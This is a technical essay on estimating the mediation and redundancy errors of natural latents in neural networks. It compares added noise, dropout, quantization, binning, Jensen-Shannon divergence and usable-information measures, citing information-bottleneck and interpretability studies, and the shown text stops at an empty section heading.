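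The same approach would work for natural latents. If we add independent Gaussian noise to the latent and both observables, the mediation and stochastic redundancy errors are sums and differences of entropies of noisy variables, such as the joint entropy of X1 and Λ. The hardest to estimate is the joint entropy of both observables and the latent. With ten neurons in each observable and one in the latent, d is 21, and the worst case requires at least about 1.8 million samples, which is feasible. Two halves of 256 neurons each would require far too many samples to be feasible.

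More noise makes accurate estimation easier, so Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes raised σ above the value that gave the best network performance. This can change the finding. In the network for the 12-bit task, compression was clear at σ = 0.005 but very mild at σ = 0.01, although the activations still clustered. Their single-neuron example shows why. The neuron has to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. With little noise, the information rises as all four activations move apart, then drops twice as the first three merge again. With more noise, those three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises.

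### Noise added only for the measurement

Adding noise to a network's recorded activations is much easier than changing the network itself. In one analysis of the 12-bit task, Saxe and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. This is more than sixty times the 0.005 that Goldfeld and colleagues used on the same task. No property of the network favours either value, and Saxe and colleagues call such noise "somewhat arbitrary".

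Noise added only for measurement doesn't pass from one layer to the next, so a later layer can appear to hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. This can't happen in a network that computes with noise, because each layer receives only the noisy output of the one before.

Rescaling is a bigger problem for a test of natural latents, since shrinking one weight and enlarging the next can change the measured information without changing the output. If the network computes with noise, the larger second weight also amplifies the noise and makes the output less accurate, so training favors a particular scale. If noise is added only to recorded activations, one can set σ to a fixed fraction of each neuron's standard deviation. This removes the dependence on scale, but it treats neurons that barely affect the next layer the same as neurons that affect it strongly.

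Adding noise can also help with estimation. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to its representation of each type of input, partly to avoid infinite mutual information. The noise also brings the representations closer to the normal distribution that the paper's method for separating shared from unique information requires.

### Dropout

Many networks already have a source of randomness in dropout, which usually switches each neuron off with some probability during training to prevent overfitting. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* proves that this kind of dropout leaves I(X;T) infinite for continuous inputs and common activation functions. Sometimes no neuron is switched off, and the information is then infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

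Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. The same paper proves that this makes the information finite in ReLU networks if the input is bounded and its probability density has an upper limit. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

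Because the noise is proportional to the activation, rescaling a neuron rescales its noise too, so the problem with the weights disappears. But the information lost now depends on the neuron's zero point. A neuron that varies between 100 and 101 loses nearly all its information to 10% noise, while one that varies between 0 and 1 keeps much of it. A ReLU neuron at exactly zero gets no noise, so the pattern of active and inactive neurons survives, and in a wide layer that pattern can still identify every image in a dataset.

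Dropout is not an entirely natural choice of noise, because continuous dropout is less common than the on-off kind and networks normally run with dropout switched off after training. The noise is also large. Adilova and colleagues used variances of 0.3 to 0.6, so the typical disturbance was 55% to 77% of the activation.

For three image classifiers trained with Gaussian dropout, the 2023 paper's estimate of I(X;T) fell during training while the binned estimate did not. The paper suggests that either the compression was not geometric or there were too few samples for binning. Adilova and colleagues later compared about 500 trained models, some with Gaussian dropout and some that learned how much noise to add. Overall, models with tighter clusters had more information about the input, the opposite of what Goldfeld and colleagues had found during training. For the dropout models, the rank correlation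 between information and cluster spread was −0.46 on the training data. In three individual training setups it was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37, so even its sign is unreliable. Adilova and colleagues caution that their results depend on the estimators.

A simple model in the same paper gives a likely reason. Information about the input can be low because the activations form tight clusters or because the noise is strong. A small mediation error is ambiguous in the same way, since the latent may explain the dependence or the noise may have hidden it. This ambiguity matters most for networks that learn their own noise level, because training can reduce the measured information just by increasing the noise.

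### Choosing the noise scale

Because σ can determine the result, researchers need a rule for setting it before they see the errors. They could base σ on the network's tolerance or its numerical precision, or use a range of scales.

#### The largest harmless perturbation

If changing an activation doesn't affect the output, the network presumably isn't using the distinction. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) proposed that when a real activation in a language model is perturbed, the output should stay almost flat and change only beyond some distance. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these flat regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network computes a single linear function.

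In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the size of the plateaus in six language models. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer, usually the second, towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median of this distance over 30 short texts exceeds a threshold.

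Some of the directions were likely features, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". The models were more sensitive to these directions than to mixtures of two of them. Mixing random directions did not change the sensitivity. An exponent p summarizes the effect. If p = 2, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse, and if p is higher, the boundary bulges outwards for mixtures. The mean p was 2.42 for the likely features and 2.03 for random directions.

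The differences between directions matter more than p when setting a noise scale. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions but abandoned it because the strength of the response varied up to 70-fold across directions by one measure. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost immediately. Isotropic noise therefore can't match the network's tolerance in every direction. Noise small enough for the most sensitive directions leaves meaningless detail in the others.

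Gaussian noise that is larger in some directions than in others would fit much better. Its contours are ellipses, which correspond to p = 2. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions breaks the plateau only about 6% further out than it would with an ellipse. This error is small compared with a 70-fold difference, but it could grow for mixtures of many directions.

The published angles still can't serve directly as noise scales. The threshold was half the largest response along the less responsive of two directions, which is a large change in output. The main result held when the threshold was halved or doubled, but the angles depend on it. They also depend on which layers are perturbed and measured. In GPT-2 Large, *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus become flatter and their edges sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement.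 For some pairs of texts, the response was nearly a straight line, with no edge at which to set σ.

Perturbing one direction is also different from adding noise to every neuron. With 4,096 neurons, independent noise of size σ on each one moves the activation vector by about 64σ. It would be safer to add the actual noise to the running network and increase it until the output probabilities change by a small amount fixed in advance, such as an average KL divergence of 0.01 bits. The researcher still chooses this threshold, but it is defined by the network's behaviour and doesn't depend on the latent under test.

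It is not settled why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction, but they also consider general robustness learned in training and a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal range. It probably doesn't matter which explanation is right for setting σ. But it does matter that noise matched to the output erases anything the network stores but doesn't use, so the errors then reflect only the information that affects its behaviour.

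#### Numerical precision

The limited precision of a network's arithmetic provides a noise scale, so researchers don't have to invent one. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same language models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, always choosing the most likely next token. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats. Switching formats typically changed the tokens' final scores by only about 0.026. That could change which token was chosen when the top two were almost tied, and one changed token often altered the rest of the text.

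This rules out the strictest version of the previous rule, in which no output may ever change. The noise allowed on a tied prompt would then be practically zero, and even switching number formats would exceed it. The tolerance therefore has to be an average over inputs.

Rounding isn't random noise either. With the right settings, Du and colleagues got identical results every time they reran a model in the same format, so the network was still deterministic and the exact information had not changed. In ordinary use, results do vary somewhat between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding errors that depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order depends on the hardware and software, not on what the network has learned.

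Numerical precision is most useful as a lower limit on the noise scale, because a distinction that disappears when the same model runs in another number format is not worth explaining. Rounding error is much too small to use as the noise scale itself. Noise of 0.2% of an activation's standard deviation, about the size of a BF16 rounding error, still leaves up to 9 bits per neuron.

#### A sweep over scales

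A researcher can also report the errors at many noise scales. Suppose a neuron outputs roughly 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, with meaningless variation of standard deviation 0.001 around each value. Take the noisy neuron as the latent, and suppose X2 determines its exact activation while X1 carries no information about it. The redundancy error from X1 is then the mutual information between the exact and noisy activations. It is about 4.3 bits at σ = 0.0001, 1.01 at σ = 0.01, 1.00 at σ = 0.3 and 0.49 at σ = 1. The error stays close to one bit between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, so the exact choice of σ hardly matters within that range.

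The errors of the noisy average of two readings change steadily with σ, so it has no such flat stretch. Sweeping σ would reveal this, but testing a single well-chosen value would not. Someone could still run the sweep and report only the scale where both errors are lowest, so researchers have to fix the range in advance, from numerical precision up to the network's tolerance. A finding is much more convincing if the errors stay small over most of that range.

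### Is the noisy network still the same network?

One objection to adding noise is that the networks people use, and want to understand, don't have it. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* makes this point about the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, which are rarely used in practice. A network trained with noise may also learn different concepts, for example by storing important quantities more redundantly to protect them. It could then pass the redundancy condition when the same network trained without noise would fail.

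Goldfeld and colleagues reply that small noise changes little, and their MNIST results support this for one small architecture. I(X;T) may also be a poor guide to how noise affects natural latents, because the conditions for a natural latent are much more specific about how information is divided between parts. Training the same architecture with and without noise and comparing the latents directly would be better evidence.

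The objection is weaker when noise is added only to the measurement, because the network is unchanged and the noise is part of how the variables are defined. Alice and Bob also still agree, since models that make the same predictions about the exact observables make the same predictions about the noisy ones. If their predictions differ slightly, adding the same noise to both can't increase the KL divergence between them. A match between their concepts then holds only down to the scale of the noise, so the result has to include σ.

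## Grouping activations into discrete values

Rounding also limits how much information an activation can carry, without any added noise. A neuron with 16 possible values holds at most 4 bits. If the latent has finitely many values, the deterministic redundancy error H(Λ|Xi) is also finite, which noise could not achieve. But it matters whether a researcher rounds the activations after recording them or the network rounds them itself and passes on only the rounded values.

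### Rounding the record or the network

Engineers usually build quantized networks, which do their own rounding, to save memory and time. If a network is instead trained at full precision and a researcher then rounds each recorded activation to the nearest of 2ᵏ evenly spaced values, this is the same as binning with 2ᵏ bins. The next layer received the unrounded activation, so it could still use whatever the rounding removed.

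If the rounding happens while the network runs, later layers receive only the rounded values. They can't distinguish two inputs that share those values at an earlier layer, so both the network and the researcher lose the information. Switching rounding on after training has the same effect, but it slightly changes the network, so the measurements describe the changed network rather than the original.

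*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) avoided the mismatch by training networks with the rounding switched on. After each layer's activation function, the networks round every activation to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activations, and only the rounded values go on to the next layer. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, stays at full precision because rounding gives no useful gradients.

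They trained such networks on the 12-bit task from the 2017 compression experiment, mostly with k = 8, or 256 values per neuron. All 4096 inputs are known, so they could list each layer's state for every input and compute its entropy exactly, with no estimator or sampling error. The 8-bit networks were about as accurate as unrounded ones.

### What the exact measurements showed

On average over 50 runs, the output layer first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input, with both tanh and ReLU. The fitting phase also appeared in the hidden layers, although the information values of most tanh layers stayed so close to the maximum that they barely changed. The only hidden layer to compress was the last one in the tanh networks. In the last hidden layer of the ReLU networks, information about the input rose slightly after about 1800 epochs.

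The results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original compression was not an artifact of binning, since it also occurs when nothing is binned afterwards. They also confirm Saxe and colleagues' finding that compression depends on the activation function. The first conclusion goes a little too far. The 2017 networks did not round their activations, so their true information was still constant, and 30 bins had shown compression in every layer, not just the last ones. The new experiment supports only the narrower claim that a tanh network can really lose information about its input late in training if its arithmetic is coarse enough.

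The precision of the activations still affects the results. With 4-bit activations, more tanh layers became distinguishable and the curves looked more like those from 2017, but the networks fitted the data somewhat worse. At 32 bits, almost no information was lost. Unlike changing the bin size, changing the bit width k changes the network itself, so each curve is correct for the network it came from.

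Width was the harder problem. On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons gave informative curves with small compression phases around epoch 1500, so the absence of compression in ReLU networks is not a general rule. But this network was only about 90% accurate. Networks with four layers of ten neurons, or with convolutional layers, reached about 95% or more, but the measured information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training, even with 8-bit activations. Ten such neurons have 2⁸⁰ possible states, about a trillion trillion, so every image can easily have its own state.

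Natural latents concern how parts of a layer share information, and quantized networks allow exact measurements of that too. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) trained MNIST classifiers with four or eight values per neuron and measured how many neurons one must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the digit. In layers of five neurons, that number fell during training and from one layer to the next. But a low number doesn't establish redundancy. If each of ten neurons is on for exactly one digit, the average is 1, yet a neuron that is off rules out only one digit.

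Their full analysis stops at five neurons because it splits the information into every possible pattern of sharing, of which there are 7,579 for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. Computing mediation and redundancy errors requires only a few entropies, so this particular limit doesn't apply to them.

### How coarsening biases each condition

Rounding the observables and rounding the latent have different effects. Take the observables first, and keep Λ fixed. Rounding them has the same effect as compressing them. If X1′ and X2′ are rounded versions of X1 and X2, then

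I(X1′;X2′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) and H(Λ|X1′) ≥ H(Λ|X1).

Coarser observables therefore make mediation look better and deterministic redundancy look worse. The stochastic redundancy error can rise or fall, because X2 can add more information about the latent when X1 is coarser, but less when X2 itself is coarser.

Now keep the observables fixed and replace Λ with a coarser version Λ′, for example by dropping its last digits. Both versions of the redundancy error can only fall. For mediation, the chain rule gives

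I(X1;X2|Λ′) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;Λ|Λ′) − I(X1;Λ|Λ′,X2).

The second term on the right is the information X1 gives about the dropped digits, and the third is the information it still gives once X2 is known. If the dropped digits explained some of the dependence between the observables, X2 usually gives much of the same information, so the third term is smaller than the second and the mediation error rises. The rise can't exceed the entropy of the dropped digits.

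Grouping occasionally lowers the mediation error. The exact average of two readings had an infinite mediation error because its later digits created dependence between the readings, while the average's sign had an error of 0.39 bits. The reduction can't exceed H(Λ|X2), which is small when the latent is already redundant, so grouping can't lower the mediation error of such a latent by much.

In a small example that shows the usual trade-off, a flower's true height is a three-digit binary number, with each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each half of a layer stores its own copy of the height. Each copy gets the first digit wrong 1% of the time, the second 10% and the third 30%, and all mistakes are independent. The latent is the true height truncated to its leading digits. Errors are measured in bits.

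| Digits kept in Λ | Mediation error | Redundancy error, H(Λ\|Xi) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0 (a constant) | 1.20 | 0 |

The last digit is mostly noise when read from only one half, so dropping it removes 0.88 bits of redundancy error and adds only 0.02 bits of mediation error. Dropping the second digit gives a much worse trade-off. This suggests turning a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one by dropping low-order digits until the rest can be read from each part. The method works only if some cut makes the latent readable from each part while it still mediates between them. Here no cut brings both errors below 0.3 bits.

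But if the researcher also cuts both stored copies to their first digit, the one-digit latent now has a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.08 bits, which looks like an excellent natural latent. The 0.34 bits of dependence that it did not explain are still in the network, in the digits that the test now excludes.

Statisticians meet the same problem when they test for conditional independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, warns that a test on discretized data applies to the discretized variables, not the original ones. Discretizing can also make conditionally independent variables look dependent, as *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) points out. In the earlier example, the two noisy readings of θ are independent given θ itself, but if we record only the sign of θ, about 0.32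 of the 0.74 bits they share remain unexplained. A researcher who rounds a good latent too coarsely may therefore reject it.

The theorem about mediators is less affected by rounding. A latent that is redundant over the rounded observables is at least as redundant over the exact ones, so any latent that mediates between the exact observables still determines it. A latent that mediates only between the rounded observables need not determine concepts stored in the discarded digits.

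### Choosing the groups

Fixed-width bins are the simplest option, and they keep measurements from different epochs on one scale. They work badly when activations vary widely in size. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a small ReLU network varied by up to a factor of 100 across layers and epochs. When a single range covered them all, every activation in some layers fell into the lowest bin.

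Chelombiev and colleagues use adaptive bins, whose boundaries move with the data. For each layer and epoch, every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten therefore doesn't change which bin each one falls in, which removes the rescaling problem. With these bins, several activation functions that don't flatten out at both ends showed compression on average, though ReLU did not. They acknowledge that they did not derive the method rigorously.

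Bins with equal counts also have a drawback for natural latents. Suppose a neuron outputs nearly 0 for 90% of inputs and nearly 1 for the rest, with tiny, meaningless variations around each value. The distinction between the two values has 0.47 bits of entropy. Ten bins with equal counts would give the neuron 3.32 bits, because nine of them would divide the cluster at 0. Unless both halves of the layer share those tiny variations, the extra entropy adds redundancy error. Fixed bins of width 0.1, placed so that no boundary runs through a cluster, would give the correct 0.47 bits.

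A single threshold is often easier to justify for the latent. Many methods for finding features, meaning directions in activation space that seem to track one concept, produce values that are zero most of the time, so "on" and "off" are natural categories. A test on GPT-2 features used such a threshold. A latent with two values has at most one bit of entropy, which makes its redundancy errors easy to bound. Thresholds are riskier for the observables. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that reducing variables to two values loses information and makes a test less able to detect dependence. If the test misses dependence that remains between the observables given the latent, mediation can appear to hold when it doesn't.

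For wide layers, researchers have grouped whole activation vectors instead of single neurons. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) calls binning each neuron infeasible for its 512-neuron layers. It instead groups 5 million vectors into 10,000 clusters of nearby points and uses the cluster number as the layer's state. This limits the state to 13.3 bits, however wide the layer is. The clusters also reflect whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what two halves of a layer share.

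*Learning is Forgetting* uses a softer version of grouping that scales to large language models. It rescales each vector to length 1, which discards the original length, then compares the vector with a set of random directions and gives the closest ones the most weight. This amounts to assigning the vector to one direction at random, with the weights as probabilities, so it combines grouping with noise. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the closest directions, and it plays the same role as a bin width.

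For a test of natural latents, the most defensible combination is probably a coarse latent with a natural threshold and observables as fine as the data allow, because coarse observables can hide a failure of mediation.

### How many neurons one can count

A layer of d neurons with m values each has mᵈ possible joint states. Estimating the mediation error from counts biases it upward, and this bias grows with the number of states. With r and s states in the two observables and n samples, the bias is about (r−1)(s−1)/(2n) nats for each value of Λ.

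The table gives the largest number of neurons each of the two observables can have if the uncorrected bias must stay below 0.01 bits. It assumes a latent with 16 values.

| Samples | On/off neurons | 4-bit neurons | 8-bit neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 14 | 3 | 1 |

A thousand times more data allows five more on/off neurons and at most one more of the others. The table is pessimistic because it counts every combination of states, and real activations use far fewer. Correcting for the bias also helps, but neither is enough to extend the measurement from three neurons to half a layer. The same requirement limits clustering to about 65 clusters for each observable with 5 million samples.

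Leaving neurons out is a form of coarsening, so it has the same one-sided effect. If three neurons on each side nearly determine Λ, so do the full halves, but the full halves may be dependent given Λ even when the three-neuron subsets are independent given Λ.

### Networks that already run at low precision

Large language models increasingly compute with few bits, so they might seem to be ready-made test objects. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, training with 8-bit numbers is now widespread. The report describes training a 12-billion-parameter model mostly with 4-bit numbers, with little loss of accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to a 550-billion-parameter model.

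Despite its 4-bit label, the NVFP4 format allows a neuron to take many more than 16 values. Each number is 0 or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a scale. Each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares an 8-bit scale, set by the largest of them, and the whole array shares a further 32-bit scale. A block therefore needs 72 bits, or 4.5 per neuron, not counting the array's scale. If a block straddles X1 and X2, a large activation in X1 changes how the format rounds the activations in X2, so the format itself creates dependence between the observables. Anyone dividing such a layer should at least cut between blocks.

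A bigger difference from Lorenzen and colleagues' networks is that only part of the computation is coarse. The inputs to matrix multiplications are 4-bit numbers, but the results come out in 16 or 32 bits. *Four Over Six* (2025), which refines the format, keeps attention, normalization and activation functions at high precision. Nemotron 3 Ultra exempts the last 16 of its 108 layers, among other parts, from the 4-bit format. A transformer also adds each layer's output to a running total, so details rounded away in one multiplication's inputs can still reach later layers through that total.

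Some models don't keep the coarse arithmetic. NVIDIA evaluated its 12-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model that trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with 4-bit multiplications and then continued in 16 bits. A researcher recording a model's activations therefore has to check which format it is running in.

The rounded inputs to a multiplication are still useful as observables because they are the values the multiplication receives, so researchers don't have to choose a bin width, and all the errors are finite. But Nemotron 3 Ultra's main activation vector has 8,192 components, or 36,864 bits at 4.5 bits each, and counting could cover only two or three components on each side. For the full vector, a researcher could use held-out predictions to bound the redundancy errors of a simple latent, as at any precision, but would have no upper bound on the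 mediation error.

Today, both conditions can realistically be measured exactly only in small networks built for the purpose. These networks need rounding in every layer, only a few neurons in each observable, and an input set small enough to run in full. Their layers also have to be narrow to avoid the sample-number trap. The two-neuron MNIST network gives some indication of how much narrow layers reduce accuracy.

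## Error measures that stay finite

Adding noise to the variables or rounding them makes the errors finite. A researcher could instead leave the variables unchanged and replace the KL divergence, which is infinite whenever the comparison distribution assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average, A = (U + V)/2:

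JS(U,V) = ½ KL(U‖A) + ½ KL(V‖A).

The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V gives it, so neither the KL terms nor the divergence can exceed 1 bit. Suppose we flip a fair coin and draw a sample from U on heads and from V on tails. The divergence is the mutual information between the sample and the coin flip, so it is zero if U and V are identical and 1 bit if they never produce the same outcome. Its square root is also a distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, which is not true of the KL divergence.

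Lorell switched to this measure in October 2025 because a proof using the KL divergence had failed. That August, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) had claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that a redundant latent Λ stays redundant if we replace its value with a new one, Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. X1 then gives no information about Λ′ beyond what X2 gives. According to their lemma, X2 also gives little information beyond what X1 gives, at most nine times the limit on the original stochastic errors.

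The proof shrank all the errors by making the latent constant most of the time, then treated the tiny KL divergences as squared distances. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this fails because the approximation needs the two distributions to give each outcome nearly the same probability, and shrinking both probabilities at the same rate leaves their ratio unchanged. They posted a counterexample with a factor above ten, and then one where the factor grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had relied on the lemma, and the paper's result had no valid proof until August 2026.

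Two alarms are enough for a counterexample to the lemma. Alarm 2 goes off with a small probability m. When it does, alarm 1 goes off half the time. When alarm 2 is silent, so is alarm 1. The observables X1 and X2 are the states of alarms 1 and 2, and Λ copies X1. The redundancy error for X1 is 0 because X1 determines Λ. Given X2, Λ is uncertain only when alarm 2 goes off, and that uncertainty is one bit, so the redundancy error for X2 is m bits.

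Now draw Λ′ from alarm 2 alone. It is on in half the cases where alarm 2 rings, whatever alarm 1 does. Someone who knows only that alarm 1 is silent gives "Λ′ is on" a probability of about m/4, so that outcome costs them log₂(4/m) bits when it happens. If m is one in a million, the error rises from 1 to 5.3 millionths of a bit. If m is one in a trillion, it rises by a factor of 10.3, which is already more than nine, and rarer alarms make it worse. (The lemma assumed that every combination has some probability, but giving the missing ones a negligible amount changes nothing here.)

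With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same two errors are about 0.31m before resampling and 0.28m after, however rare the alarms are, because no single surprise can add more than a fixed amount to the error. A commenter on Lorell's post guessed at the same cause. The original KL errors give little weight to combinations that were rare before resampling, but resampling can make them common.

#### The resampling theorem

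Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proves what the earlier post had claimed, and extends it to mediation. Write ε₁ and ε₂ for the redundancy errors from X1 and from X2, and ε_med for the mediation error, all measured with the new divergence. If we redraw the latent from X2, its redundancy error from X2 is zero, and the other two errors are at most

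(2√ε₂ + √ε₁)² and (2√ε₂ + √ε_med)².

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med), which is the simpler form of the theorem.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let P be the original joint distribution, and let R₁ and R₂ be the versions in which we redraw the latent from X1 or from X2. By definition, R₁ is √ε₁ away from P and R₂ is √ε₂ away. The resampled latent has the distribution R₂. To find its remaining redundancy error, we redraw it once more, this time from X1, and measure the distance from R₂ to the resulting distribution, R₂′. The distance from R₂ to R₁ is at most √ε₂ + √ε₁, the sum of their distances from P. Redrawing the latent from X1 turns P into R₁ and R₂ into R₂′. Since redrawing is a kind of averaging and can't increase the distance between two distributions, R₁ and R₂′ are at most √ε₂ apart. The distance from R₂ to R₂′ is therefore at most 2√ε₂ + √ε₁, and squaring this gives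 the bound. A similar argument gives the mediation bound.

Lorell also searched numerically for violations of the bounds in systems of three binary variables and found none. The bounds are fairly loose, however. If all three original errors equal ε, the sharper bounds are 9ε, which reaches the ceiling of 1 bit at ε ≈ 0.11, so the theorem guarantees nothing for larger errors.

### What the ceiling hides

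For a continuous latent in a deterministic network, the new measure is finite but useless, because it gives every such latent the same score whether or not the network has learned anything. The true distribution contains only combinations in which Λ = f(X1,X2) exactly. If we redraw Λ from X1 alone, the equation holds with probability zero. The two distributions therefore don't overlap, and the redundancy error is 1 bit. The mediation error is 1 bit for the same reason.

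Rounding the latent brings the error below the ceiling, but how far below depends on the resolution. Suppose X2 determines Λ, and Λ is equally likely to take any of 2ᵏ values given X1, so k bits are undetermined.

| Bits of Λ that X1 leaves undetermined | KL error (bits) | Jensen-Shannon error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.9999 |

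Each halving of the bin width adds one undetermined bit, so a researcher who accepts errors below 0.5 bits could make the same neuron pass or fail by changing the bin width. The sample-number trap also remains. When every recorded value is unique, redrawing Λ from X1 returns the recorded Λ, so any measure of the difference between them is zero.

A small Jensen-Shannon error is also a weaker guarantee than a small KL error. Suppose X1 determines Λ for 99% of inputs and leaves 1,000 bits undetermined for the other 1%, which is possible if Λ is a long text. The Jensen-Shannon error is at most 0.01 bits, but H(Λ|X1) is 10 bits. The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable depends on H(Λ|X1).

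Switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence solved a problem in a proof, but I don't think it solves any of the measurement problems. It doesn't make estimation easier. A classifier that learns to tell true samples from redrawn ones gives only a lower bound on the divergence, as MINE does for mutual information.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

A different approach is to count only the information that some realistic predictor could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but nobody without the key can use any of it. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and define

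H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average −log₂ f(Y|X) that any predictor f in V achieves.

The usable information from X to Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y) is the best score that predictors in the family V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the best score they can achieve when they see it. V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that seeing X never makes the best score worse. If V contains every possible predictor, the definitions reduce to ordinary entropy and mutual information.

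*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) adds the conditional form required for natural latents. The information that X adds about Y beyond C is H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,X). The paper estimates this with two probes (small models trained to predict a property from activations), one given only C and the other given both C and X. In the language model ELMo, an ordinary comparison with the word embeddings showed 0.04 bits more information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer than in the second. Conditioning on the embeddings reduced the gap to 0.02 bits.

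They also point out that a code giving each sentence its own integer has as much mutual information with any property as a language model's representation does. Usable information largely avoids this sample-number trap because a linear probe can't do much with arbitrary integers on new sentences. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if the log-probabilities are bounded and the family isn't too complex, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/√N.

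For continuous latents, that limit makes the error depend on resolution again. For example, the exact average of the two noisy readings had an infinite redundancy error. If the predictors are linear with a fixed Gaussian spread of variance ½, the usable version of the error is 0.16 bits, but multiplying the average by ten raises it to 16 bits. If the spread can vary, the error is infinite again.

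#### Redundancy survives, mediation doesn't

With a discrete latent, the held-out cross-entropy that bounds H(Λ|X1) from above is also an estimate of H_V(Λ|X1), so a small usable redundancy error guarantees a small true one.

The natural counterpart of the mediation error is H_V(X2|Λ) − H_V(X2|Λ,X1). If X1 and X2 are linked only by a random table that no predictor in V can learn, this error is zero by definition, so the researcher no longer has to rule such tables out. But the error can be positive even when Λ is a perfect mediator. For example, if Λ is two random bits and both observables record whether the bits match, Λ determines both observables and so mediates perfectly. A linear predictor can't compute from the two bits whether they match, but it can read X2 directly from X1 because the two are equal, so the usable mediation error is 1 bit.

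The main theorem also fails, for example in a layer of four on/off neurons split into two pairs, X1 and X2. The neurons are random except that the two in X1 match exactly when the two in X2 do. Let Λ′ record whether they match. A small network can compute Λ′ from either pair, so its redundancy errors are zero. But if the same kind of network predicts one pair from the other and gives a separate probability for each neuron, it does no better than chance, because each neuron is on half the time whatever the other pair's values are. By this measure a constant mediates perfectly in both directions, so the theorem would require the constant to determine Λ′, yet Λ′ still has a full bit of uncertainty. A predictor that outputs the neurons one at a time, each given the ones before, would capture the bit that the two pairs share.

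Three familiar rules of information no longer hold here:

- Usable information isn't symmetric. Some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so X1 may predict X2 but not the other way round.
- Processing can create usable information, as decryption does. Compressing the observables can therefore raise the mediation error, which is impossible with the ordinary one.
- The chain rule fails. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note this for their own entropy for observers with limited computing time, where the joint entropy minus the entropy of X is generally not the entropy of Y given X.

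The theorem's proof uses symmetry and the chain rule to split the information that X1 shares with X2 and Λ′, so it stops at that step.

The definition used by Finzi and colleagues fits deterministic networks in one respect. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string's ordinary entropy is at most the length of the seed, but its entropy to an observer with limited time is nearly the full length of the string. The late digits of an activation are probably similar, because the input fixes them but no realistic predictor could use them. An observer-relative measure would count them as noise, without anyone having to add any.

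Work on quantum information suggests how the theorem might be repaired. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) recovers a data processing rule by counting the computation that the processing takes, and also proves a form of the chain rule. A natural latent theorem might hold in a similar way if the model that predicts Λ′ from Λ gets more computing power than the predictors in the assumptions. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) keeps data processing and an upper limit, but leaves the two quantities that the conditions need, mutual information and conditional entropy, to later work.

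### Sliced mutual information

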